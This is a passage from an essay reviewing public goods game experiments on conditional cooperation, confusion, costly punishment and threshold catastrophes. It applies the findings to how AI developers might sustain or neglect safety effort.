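Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should take account of what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. Only 25% gave it, as would be expected from random guessing among the four options, but 53% chose "yes", which suggests that they were not guessing. Asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, compared with 28% who had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

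### Does decay depend on how easy the game is to learn?

If players learn by trial and error, contributions should fall faster when a player's own choice has more effect on her earnings. Burton-Chellew and West measured this effect as a share of the whole range of possible earnings. With *n* players and a return of *a*, it is

(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *a*) + *a*(*n* − 1)]

In the Zurich game, a player's own decision can change her earnings by up to 12 tokens, and the other three players' decisions can change them by up to 24, so her decision accounts for one third of the total possible change. If each contributed token returned 0.8 tokens to every player, those figures would be 4 and 48, and her share would be about 8%. She would then find it hard to notice that contributing costs her anything.

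Burton-Chellew and West tested the idea on 216 people who put coins into a "black box" and saw how many came out, without knowing that they were in a public goods game or that other players affected the result. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where a player had 43% of the influence over their own payoff, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In versions where that share was 11% or 12%, contributions ended at just over half. So trial and error can produce the decline even when people can't be disappointed in other players, although only where the game is easy to learn.

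The 237 published games followed the same pattern, with faster declines in smaller groups and at lower returns. Burton-Chellew and West also tried models in which fair-minded players react to unfairness, or are more patient when contributions do more good, but none fitted as well. Matching could still explain the pattern. Those models assume that the mix of types stays the same at every return, but people might match less fully when matching costs them more. That would also make contributions fall faster at low returns, and group averages cannot show which explanation is right.

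Ten other games they analysed, in which the return was above 1, provide better evidence of confusion. Contributing everything was best for both the player and the group, yet the 255 players began by contributing only 66% of their tokens on average. Neither selfishness nor altruism explains why they held back a third. Spite might, but misunderstanding seems more likely.

### Are conditional cooperators just confused?

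Several researchers doubt that learning explains as much as the learning account claims. One objection is that people may treat computers as partners out of habit, in which case giving to them is not proof of confusion. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* found that people cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but less often with a roulette wheel. This objection is weaker against Burton-Chellew and Guérin, who had told people that the computers would choose at random and had tested whether they understood.

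In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information. They concluded that simple learning cannot generate the kind of decline that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators. Their conclusion may differ from the black-box result partly because the teams used different games, since learning in the black-box games depended heavily on group size and the return.

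The best reply to the claim that people match others out of confusion comes from Fallucchi and colleagues, who found that strong conditional cooperators matched others only when matching raised the group's earnings. In one of their games, the contribution that earns a player the most falls from 9 tokens to 4 as the others' average rises from 0 to 20. The typical strong conditional cooperator followed this selfish schedule until their contribution fell to 7 tokens, then matched the others' average one for one as it rose further. Someone copying others out of confusion would be very unlikely to produce this V-shaped schedule.

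Only four of the 148 participants regularly made choices in all three new games that left both themselves and the others worse off. Strong matchers took about as long to answer the control questions as players who maximised their own earnings (115 and 113 seconds on average), while people who gave a middling amount whatever the others did took 201 seconds.

But strong matchers were only 27% of the sample, and the weaker matchers were hard to distinguish from selfish players in two of the new games. Participants also saw no results between decisions, so the experiment cannot show directly what causes cooperation to decay over repeated rounds.

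One comparison in the same paper even supports the learning account. Fallucchi and colleagues labelled each token with what it would earn if kept or contributed, and people who chose without knowing what others would do contributed less than in three earlier experiments. Those who maximised their own earnings gave 0.5 tokens on average, compared with 3.2 in the earlier experiments, and strong matchers gave 6.1, compared with 10.2. The participants came from different universities, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. If they explain most of it, clearer payoffs remove much of the generosity at the start of the game but leave people largely as willing to match others.

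### The argument over a quiz

In 2024 the dispute moved to how well people understand the game after proper instruction. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave subjects more training before they played with either people or computers. With this training, the distribution of types differed significantly between the two conditions, and subjects contributed more when playing with people. The researchers concluded that social preferences, not confusion, drive contributions.

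Subjects in both experiments had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could start. Only 2.5% in one experiment and 4% in the other then failed a test of understanding, which asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own earnings if the others had contributed 30 in total.

In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed instead to the 74% of participants in the second experiment who gave the wrong answer when asked whether the best contribution depends on what the others do. Strømland and his co-authors argue that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. For example, a person might know that contributing zero pays best once the others' contributions are fixed, and still believe that her own choice could influence theirs in the same round. The paper also cites an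 earlier study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question much like the easier one, again after a quiz.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that there was no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the extra training made the difference. They also noted that people still contributed substantially to the computers. Wang and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al.*, answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

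The critics have the stronger argument about the title, since an experiment in which three quarters of people fail a basic question about the payoffs can't rule out confusion. But the gap between 4% and 74% shows how much the measured amount of confusion depends on the question. The finding that trained players treat people and computers differently still stands, and it is hard to explain if those players have no social preferences.

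### Do people stop wanting to match?

Both accounts usually assume that a person's type stays fixed during the game. For Fischbacher and Gächter, only expectations change, and on the learning account, a selfish person stays selfish and only gets better at acting selfishly. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) tested this assumption in *The stability of conditional cooperation* by asking people for their full schedule in every round instead of once.

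The 134 participants played ten rounds of a two-player game, with a randomly drawn partner each time. Each had 100 tokens and could give the other player none, 50 or all of them, and the experimenters tripled whatever was given. In every round, participants stated how they would respond to each of the three amounts.

In an experiment by Andreozzi and colleagues, 67% of participants started as conditional cooperators and 22% as selfish. Of the 54 people who started as exact matchers, only 16 (30%) still used mainly that strategy in the last five rounds, whereas 27 of the 35 who started as selfish (77%) were still mainly selfish. Very few people switched from selfishness to matching. Falling expectations about others' contributions explained part of the change, but even after allowing for them, the researchers found that the odds of someone using a matching strategy fell by about a sixth every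 round.

People may have stopped matching because they learned that it doesn't pay. Andreozzi and colleagues lean towards this explanation but give two others. One is that matchers become less willing to cooperate once they discover that other people would exploit them. To test this, they showed some participants their partner's whole strategy. These participants did not give up matching any faster than the others, so this discovery probably wasn't the main reason for the decline. The other explanation is that people cooperated early on because they might meet the same partner, or that partner's partners, again, and stopped as the end approached.

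The result is also hard to reconcile with the Zurich experiment. Fischbacher and Gächter had subjects fill in the contribution table before the ten rounds in half of the sessions and after them in the other half. If experience turned matchers into free riders, there should have been many more free riders in the sessions with the table at the end. There were 18, compared with 14 in the other sessions, a difference that chance easily explains. Andreozzi and colleagues suggest that filling in the table ten times, with real consequences each time, makes people think harder about it. This is plausible, but they call it speculation.

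### What each side has shown

Fischbacher and Gächter have shown that imperfect matching is enough to produce a decline of about the right size and shape, but not why people match imperfectly. Their simulation takes the students' tables as given, so it would produce the same decline whether the students filled them in out of fairness or through a misunderstanding.

Burton-Chellew and his co-authors have shown that mistakes inflate early contributions, and that people contribute less once they see what contributing costs them. But the researchers go too far in suggesting that most conditional cooperators misread the game. Misreading is a hard way to explain the V-shaped schedules, and most of Fallucchi and colleagues' strong matchers seem to have matched others on purpose.

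The two processes probably also reinforce each other. Suppose that three players match in full and the fourth contributes 10 tokens because she misunderstands the payoffs. The group stays at 10 tokens until she learns that keeping her tokens pays better. Once she stops contributing, the others each give 6.7 tokens in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. An experimenter would see all four players contribute less, although only one had learned anything about the payoffs and the other three were reacting to her.

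### Why the cause matters for AI developers

AI companies can hire people who understand payoffs much better than a student who has read two pages of instructions. If the early cooperation in these experiments is mostly a mistake, a well-advised company might free ride from the start. The typical first-round figure of about half would then be a poor guide to how much safety effort developers will make.

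Good advice doesn't necessarily favour free riding, though. Players in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment knew there would be nine rounds, whereas developers don't know when their competition will end. A selfish company that expects to face the same rivals for years may have good reason to match their safety effort.

Developers may also wrongly learn from experience that safety work doesn't benefit them. They have no payoff formula, so to some extent they are like the subjects who put coins into a black box. Their budgets show what safety work costs but not the catastrophes it prevents. A company that judged by its own results could gradually cut safety work that was in its interest.

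If disappointment is the main cause, credible evidence of what rivals are doing could help a great deal. If four developers were each willing to match the others in full but could see only 80% of one another's safety effort, their effort would fall from 10 to 8 to 6.4, as in the second row of the worked example. None would mean to do less than its share, but each would think the others were falling short. Showing them the missing 20% would stop the decline.

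Evidence would not help if the developers really meant to do 80% of what their rivals did, and it could make things worse. The Zurich students were slow to give up their hopeful expectations, and when Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who immediately believed the latest figures, contributions collapsed much faster.

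## What stops the decay?

Economists have tested punishment more than any other remedy. When players can pay to reduce a free rider's earnings, contributions usually stop falling and often rise, but the group can lose more money to punishment than it gains from the extra cooperation. Other remedies change what players expect of one another, who may share in the fund, or when a contribution takes effect.

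### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage to the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. After contributing, players saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce the earnings of any of them, which economists call costly punishment. They could assign each player up to ten points, and each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 4 for three, 9 for five and 30 for ten.

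The 112 students played ten rounds with the punishment stage and ten without it. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others were randomly regrouped every round and had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again. The screen listed the others' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a personal reputation or take revenge on a particular person for an earlier round.

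| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In one group, all four players gave 0 at the end of the rounds without punishment and 20 at the end of the rounds with it.

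Selfish players would never pay to punish anyone in the last round or, by backward induction, in any earlier round. But many of the students did punish, and more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average. Players in fixed groups who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders.

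Punishment on that scale easily outweighs the gain from free riding. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if she also contributes everything, but 6.8 punishment points would cut her earnings to about 14. Even if the other three each spent one token to assign her a single point, she would end up with 30.8, less than if she had contributed.

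A threat like this costs nothing when it succeeds, because a group in which everyone contributes has nobody to punish. It also works before anyone carries it out, since contributions jumped in the first round with punishment. Some of that jump may be the usual recovery after a restart, but probably not all of it. All six fixed groups that began with the ordinary rounds gave more at the start of the punishment rounds than at the start of the experiment. Groups that began with punishment gave less after the restart, once the threat was gone.

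Fehr and Gächter cite a model in which even a fair-minded minority can enforce full contributions if its members can punish others. Without punishment, a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating. At the rate of free riding found in Zurich, most small groups would contain a free rider, but the model suggests that groups able to punish could still cooperate.

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average and rewards by 0.51, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If cooperation follows a bell curve, 0.70 means the average person in a group with punishment cooperates more than about 76% of people in groups without it. Punishment worked better when groups stayed together, and both kinds of incentive worked better when they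 cost something to administer, perhaps because paying for them is a sign of good motives. These figures measure only cooperation and don't account for the cost of the incentives.

### Is punishment worth what it costs?

Punishment often isn't worth it in short games. Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that ten rounds were too few to judge, so they had 207 people play in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token contributed paid 0.5 to every member, and a player could punish another by giving up one token to take three from them. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that punishment raised average contributions by 3.6 tokens in the short games and 9.6 in the long ones. It reduced earnings by 4.7 tokens a round in the short games but raised them by about 3 in the long ones.

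These figures give a rough idea of how much punishment there was. When everyone contributes one more token, each member earns half a token more. The extra contributions in the short games were therefore worth 1.8 tokens a round to each player. Since earnings still fell by 4.7 tokens, punishment must have cost about 6.5 tokens per player each round. In the long games, the extra contributions were worth 4.8 tokens and punishment cost a little under 2.

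Players in the long games contributed more and punished less in the first ten rounds than people who knew they would play only ten, according to Yong. In Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter said that in the long run "punishment just works as a threat". Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round. Some people still punished free riders in that round, though they had nothing to gain by it. Sefton attributed this to emotion in a University of Nottingham release, *The benefits of punishment* (2008).

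Later experiments only partly confirm the long-run benefit. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports a similar 50-round game in which players had to contribute everything or nothing. When each token spent on punishment destroyed three tokens, the usual rate, players earned 23.7 tokens a round, compared with 22.8 without punishment, and chance could easily explain the difference. When each token spent destroyed six, players earned 25.5, which was significantly more than without punishment.

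### Revenge and the punishment of cooperators

Most of these experiments hide who punished whom, which makes revenge difficult. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) made revenge easier in one version of its 30-round game. Players kept the same identification numbers throughout, saw who had punished whom, and could answer punishment with more punishment for as long as someone wanted to continue. A second version had a single anonymous punishment stage in each round, and a third had no punishment.

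Contributions averaged 12.6 tokens with retaliation, 13.5 with anonymous punishment and 5.2 without punishment. The possibility of revenge therefore did little harm to cooperation, but it reduced what players earned. In the second half of the game, they earned 27.7 tokens a round with anonymous punishment and 22.7 without any. Continued feuding among some players held earnings to 24.3 with retaliation, which was not significantly more than without punishment. With only ten groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. AI companies know one another's names, so they would be playing the version with retaliation.

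People also punish those who contribute. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same ten-round game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. The paper defines punishment as antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders.

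With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of players' tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. Without punishment, Melbourne had the lowest average of any city, at 4.9 tokens, but it averaged 14.1 with punishment. Athens averaged 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment produced an at least weakly significant increase in contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

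The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed, with a correlation of −0.90. Low contributions may partly be a cause of antisocial punishment, since students in cities that spent a lot on it had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had experienced it. Revenge is a likely motive, because students punished cooperators more after being punished themselves in the previous round. Cheung found that low contributors who punish antisocially do not single out high contributors, and that they expect others to punish them. This looks more like pre-emptive retaliation than contempt for cooperators.

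Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. They conclude that informal punishment complements formal law rather than replacing it. If the same holds for AI, developers would be more likely to police one another successfully within a single well-run legal system than across rival states.

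Outside the laboratory, fear of revenge may deter people from punishing the worst offenders. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment in which people were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, and worried more about counter-punishment when the violation was serious.

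### Punishment by mistake

Ambrus and Greiner mainly wanted to know what happens when players sometimes get false information about each other's contributions. They had 339 students play in groups of three. In half of the groups, a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of being shown to the others as not having contributed. These errors did not affect what players earned, and everyone knew how often they happened.

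| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular (1 token destroys 3) | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong (1 token destroys 6) | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With errors, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left players about 3 tokens a round worse off than players who could not punish. Ambrus and Greiner describe this loss as significant, but it was not significant in a simple comparison of group averages (p = 0.32). Strong punishment kept contributions high, and the gains roughly covered its cost. Players kept punishing throughout the 50 rounds, so a longer game would probably not have helped.

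Even a 10% error rate will make at least one member look like a free rider in 27% of rounds when all three contribute every time. In a group of five, this would happen in 41% of rounds. Accusations also become less reliable as cooperation improves. If players contribute 48% of the time, as they did with regular punishment, only about one in twelve apparent free riders has really contributed. If they contributed 95% of the time, about two in three would have.

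Players who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Punishing actual free riders was also less effective than when records were accurate, possibly because they thought they might be punished because of a false record even if they contributed.

AI developers would probably misjudge one another's safety effort more than 10% of the time. A company may do safety work that it keeps secret, or that its rivals count as product development. If the others then punish it, they may discourage the effort they wanted. Developers would therefore need better measurement, for example by embedded evaluators, before any serious attempt at punishment.

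### Remedies without punishment

Communication can help even though it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Settling what people expect from one another may be enough. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* that a simple appeal to players' goodwill could produce high rates of cooperation over many rounds without any punishment.

Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, compared a message with fines. Groups of four played five ordinary rounds, ten rounds with either the message or fines, and then fifteen more ordinary rounds. In the message condition, 40 students read before every choice that it was best for them and their group if everyone contributed 20 tokens. In the other condition, 40 students could fine one another, paying a quarter of a token for each token taken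 away. The fines raised contributions more, but contributions dropped suddenly when the fines ended. The message had a smaller effect that lasted, and free riders increased their contributions after the message stopped.

The paper acknowledges that the students may simply have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. A neutral experimenter is also easier to believe than a competitor. If three full matchers trust a free rider who promises to contribute and then doesn't, she gains at their expense, and they then have reason to give less. Developers who talked to one another, as far as competition law allowed, would still need a way to check that promises were kept.

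Exclusion is harsher than punishment but can be less of a burden on those who impose it. Fehr and Gächter recall the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. They also describe a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which selfish players who can ostracise defectors cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma except the last.

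The payoff formula helps explain why a threat of exclusion can be credible. When three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors earn 24 tokens each. If they exclude the free rider from the fund and the return stays at 0.4, they still earn 24, while her earnings fall from 44 to 20. Carrying out the threat costs them nothing, so they don't have to be angry to do it. But if they mistakenly exclude a player who would have contributed everything, each of them loses 8 tokens a round.

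Exclusion works only where members can withhold the benefit. Developers could restrict unpublished safety research, warnings about attacks or a shared safety certificate to companies that do their part, but they can't exclude anyone from a lower risk of catastrophe.

The last remedy is a binding rule under which a contribution takes effect only if others contribute too. Suppose that each of the four players names an amount and the rule makes everyone contribute the lowest amount named, *m*. Each player then earns

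*20 − m + 0.4 × 4m = 20 + 0.6m*

Naming 20 is now safe, because if somebody else names less, the player contributes only that lower amount. If nobody names less, everyone earns 32. A selfish player can never do better by naming a lower number. The rule removes both the temptation to free ride and the fear of exploitation that Bartosch and Mischkowski measured.

This works so well because nobody can opt out. Suppose instead that players can choose whether to join, and the rule takes effect once three have joined. The three members contribute 20 and earn 24 each, while the outsider earns 44. None of the three wants to leave, because the rule would then collapse and they would earn 20. A rule binding only two players would leave them worse off than no rule, since they would earn 16 each by contributing everything. The outsider has no reason to join the other three, since she would then earn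 only 32. Requiring all four to join would remove the advantage of staying out, but it would also let any one player block the agreement.

A conditional rule also needs someone to enforce it. A pledge without penalties, such as the AI companies' White House accord, leaves a selfish company free to sign and then do less. The remedies differ in what else they require:

| Remedy | Knowing who did what | Power to impose a cost | Continuing relationship |
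|---|---|---|---|
| Costly punishment | Yes, for each player | Yes | Yes, if the gains are to exceed the costs |
| Communication | Yes, to check promises | No | Helpful, because a broken promise then has consequences |
| Exclusion | Yes, for each player | Yes, through control of the shared benefit | Yes |
| Binding conditional rule | Yes, to check compliance | Yes, through a court or other enforcer | No |

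### Who could do this among AI developers?

Rivals have the technical knowledge to judge one another's safety work, and the leading companies expect to deal with one another again. But they lack a good way to punish free riders. The obvious punishment is to withdraw their own safety effort, which also harms others. In the four-player game, a contributor who withdraws her 20 tokens lowers the free rider's earnings by 8, but she also lowers those of the other two contributors by 8 each and gains 12 herself. To the other players, this looks the same as free riding. With AI, the people harmed would include the public, which has no say in the decision.

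Public criticism is better targeted and costs almost nothing, but it seems to be weaker. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compared it directly with costly punishment. Costly punishment reduced earnings in the early rounds, but earnings then rose steadily. With public disapproval, earnings declined over time.

A company that accuses a competitor of negligence may win customers by doing so, which makes the accusation suspect. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* tested a similar situation with 668 people, some of whom could take money from a player who had treated another unfairly. Cooperation was less stable when the punishers received a bonus for punishing. People would probably take safety complaints more seriously from someone who gained nothing by making them.

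Customers can punish a developer by taking their money elsewhere. But most of them can't see how much safety work went into a product, and a customer who gives up the best model bears all of the inconvenience for a tiny share of the benefit. Punishing is therefore itself a public good on which other customers can free ride. A government department or large bank that buys on a long contract is better placed, because it can demand an audit as a condition of renewal.

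Employees know far more, at least about their own company, and losing its best researchers hurts it immediately. But they can punish only their own employer, and if those who worry about safety resign, the remaining staff may be less cautious, so threatening to leave could do more good than leaving.

Insurers could inspect a developer every year and charge more for poor safety practice. This penalty would be targeted, repeated and hard to retaliate against. However, an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so premiums would reflect the risk of ordinary accidents much better than the risk of a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

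Regulators come closest to meeting all the requirements. They can compel disclosure, fine a particular company and remain in place for decades. Balliet and colleagues found that incentives worked about equally well whether they came from a central authority or from the players themselves. But a regulator's power ends at the border, and several experiments suggest ways regulation could go wrong even domestically.

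Official incentives may weaken informal ones. Fuster and Meier, in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, paid people to contribute in a game where they could also punish one another. Players punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the payments. A fine may also reduce a developer's safety budget. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) argue that when punishment reduces what people can contribute later, heavy early punishment may wipe out the gains from a longer game, but cooperation may also break down if people avoid punishing altogether.

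A temporary regime may have little lasting effect. One example is the sudden drop that Nakagawa and colleagues observed. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, also found that fines raised contributions the most while they lasted, but that the effect of rewards persisted much more strongly afterwards.

Punishment helps only if it enforces the right behavior. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which players used punishment to enforce contributions even though contributing was wasteful for the group. Similarly, if developers or regulators punished companies for publishing too few safety reports, companies would probably publish more, but the additional reports might not make anyone safer.

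## Does the risk of a shared catastrophe change behaviour?

The prospect of a shared loss can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. Groups that know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid the loss often succeed. Groups can fail when they are unsure of the amount, particularly when one careless member can cause the loss alone.

### When one contribution decides the outcome

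Suppose that four players have 20 tokens each and must put 40 tokens into a fund between them. Unlike the fund in the basic public goods game, this one pays nothing back. If the group reaches 40, everyone keeps their remaining tokens. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything they kept. A selfish player's best choice depends on what the other three give:

| Others' total | Needed from her | Expected earnings if she gives it | Expected earnings if she gives nothing | Best choice |
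|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (impossible) | – | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 35 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Everyone giving 10 tokens is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own contribution. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach 40 alone. Other equilibria are unequal, such as two players giving 15 and two giving 5. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a two-player version in which a pair must recycle 84 of 112 items to earn a bonus. If one partner recycles all 56 of her items, the other needs to recycle only 28. So even players who all want to reach the threshold can disagree about how much each should contribute.

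The table also shows why reciprocity is more complicated near a threshold. When the others' total rises from 20 to 25, the player's best contribution jumps from 0 to 15, because reaching the threshold is now worth the tokens she must add. Economists would call the players' efforts complements at this point. As the others' total rises further, the efforts become substitutes: her best contribution falls by one token for each token they add, because she needs to add less to reach the threshold. A selfish player could therefore look like a conditional cooperator and soon afterwards like a free rider, without any change in what she wants.

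She doesn't need to trust the others much for contributing to be worthwhile. Suppose she thinks they will either give 30 tokens between them or fall too far short for her to make up the difference. Giving 10 is then worthwhile if she thinks the chance that they will give 30 is more than one in nine. If the risk of losing everything were 50% instead of 90%, she would have to be certain that they would give 30.

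### How often groups succeed

Manfred Milinski and his colleagues ran a larger version of this game in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people started with €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 in a shared fund, with each person giving €0, €2 or €4 a round. If they succeeded, they kept the rest of their money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If they failed, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the money they had left, depending on the group.

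| Risk of loss | Each player keeps if all pay an equal share | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear financial reason to cooperate. At 10%, a group earned more on average by accepting the risk, so missing the target was not a failure of cooperation in the usual sense. The result at 90% is discouraging because half of the groups missed the target even though everyone knew what it was and stood to gain a lot by reaching it.

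Groups in threshold experiments have generally succeeded more often when the benefit was large compared with the cost of reaching the threshold, and less often when the group was larger. Refunds also help. In the four-player example, a player who gets her tokens back after a failure risks nothing by contributing 10, although she may still hope that the others will contribute enough without her. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) found that a money-back guarantee encouraged contributions, and that groups did better when members could give any amount instead of all or nothing.

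Refunds may matter less when contributions also do some good below the threshold. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, combined this kind of benefit with a benefit for reaching the threshold, and almost all of their groups reached it. Automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly, and optional refunds, chosen afterwards, did relatively poorly. These results are mildly good news for AI safety, where refunds are mostly impossible. A developer that delays a model by six months can't get the six months back if its rivals release theirs anyway.

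### Rich and poor players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, used the 50% version with 240 students in Germany. The computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 a round from each player. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players had €28 left and the "rich" ones still had €40. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements during the game about how much they planned to give.

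| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each condition, chance could easily account for the difference between five successes and two. Still, the payoffs give a reason to expect inequality to make success less likely. If all six players gave €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody gave anything more. A poor player could expect €14 either way. The poor therefore gained on average only if the rich gave more than the poor did.

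In a questionnaire after the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should contribute more. AI developers could easily have a similar disagreement, with small companies saying that the leaders can afford more safety work and the leaders saying that everyone should meet the same standard.

### More effort or less?

Early contributions seem to encourage further ones. Tavoni and colleagues let the students choose how much to give from the fourth round onwards. In that round, players in groups that went on to succeed gave €1.92 on average, compared with €1.25 in groups that failed. The gap was larger among the rich players in unequal groups, who gave €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failed ones.

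In successful groups, the rich and the poor each paid about €20 in total. The computer took €12 of this from the poor, who chose to give the other €8 or so. In failing groups, the rich gave only €12.83, and the poor chose to give only about €6.17. If the poor had mainly been making up for what the rich did not pay, they would have given more in the failing groups.

This doesn't prove that the rich players' generosity caused the poor to give more. Some groups may have had more cooperative members. Rich and poor players in a failing group also give less once the target is out of reach, because their best option is then to keep their remaining money and hope the catastrophe doesn't happen. Six players can add at most €24 in the last round, so a group with less than €96 before that round can no longer reach the €120 target. The failing unequal groups finished with €93 on average.

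A shortfall late in the game can produce either response. If success is still possible, a player who has already given €20 may sensibly give more than her share to save what the group has invested. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that cooperative players coped better with a growing shortfall when group members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. These players increased their contributions as failure approached, while genuine free riders did not respond.

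The clearest evidence that people also leave work to others comes from *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), which put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. In some groups, everyone lost €15 unless contributions added up to 150, so an equal share was 15 tokens. In the others, everyone lost €15 unless every member gave at least 15, so nobody could make up for anyone else. When others could cover a shortfall, 14% of students gave less than 15 and six of ten groups succeeded, compared with 1% of students and nine of ten groups when nobody could.

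People tend to respond to others' effort by contributing more while success is in doubt, and less when success looks likely and somebody else could finish the job. For AI developers, a rival's early investment in a shared safety problem may do more to encourage them to invest than the same investment made when the problem is nearly solved.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

For most real dangers, people don't know exactly how much effort would be enough to prevent catastrophe. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted how much uncertainty about the tipping point a group should be able to tolerate before collective action fails, then tested the prediction with 500 students.

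Each member of a ten-person group could buy ten poker chips for the common project at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everybody lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. For the others, a computerised wheel chose the number from a range centred on 150 after they had decided how many to buy.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the five cents she gets back. If the target could be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of missing it by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to her. Buying the chip is therefore in her own interest only if

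*15/R ≥ 0.95*, or *R ≤ 15.8*

Within that limit, everyone buying enough chips to be completely safe is an equilibrium, but outside it the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy any. Before deciding, the students made non-binding pledges, which the whole group could see.

| Chips needed | Average pledge | Average contribution | Students who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
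| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 for certain, 6 with at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | None for certain, 1 with a 7% chance |

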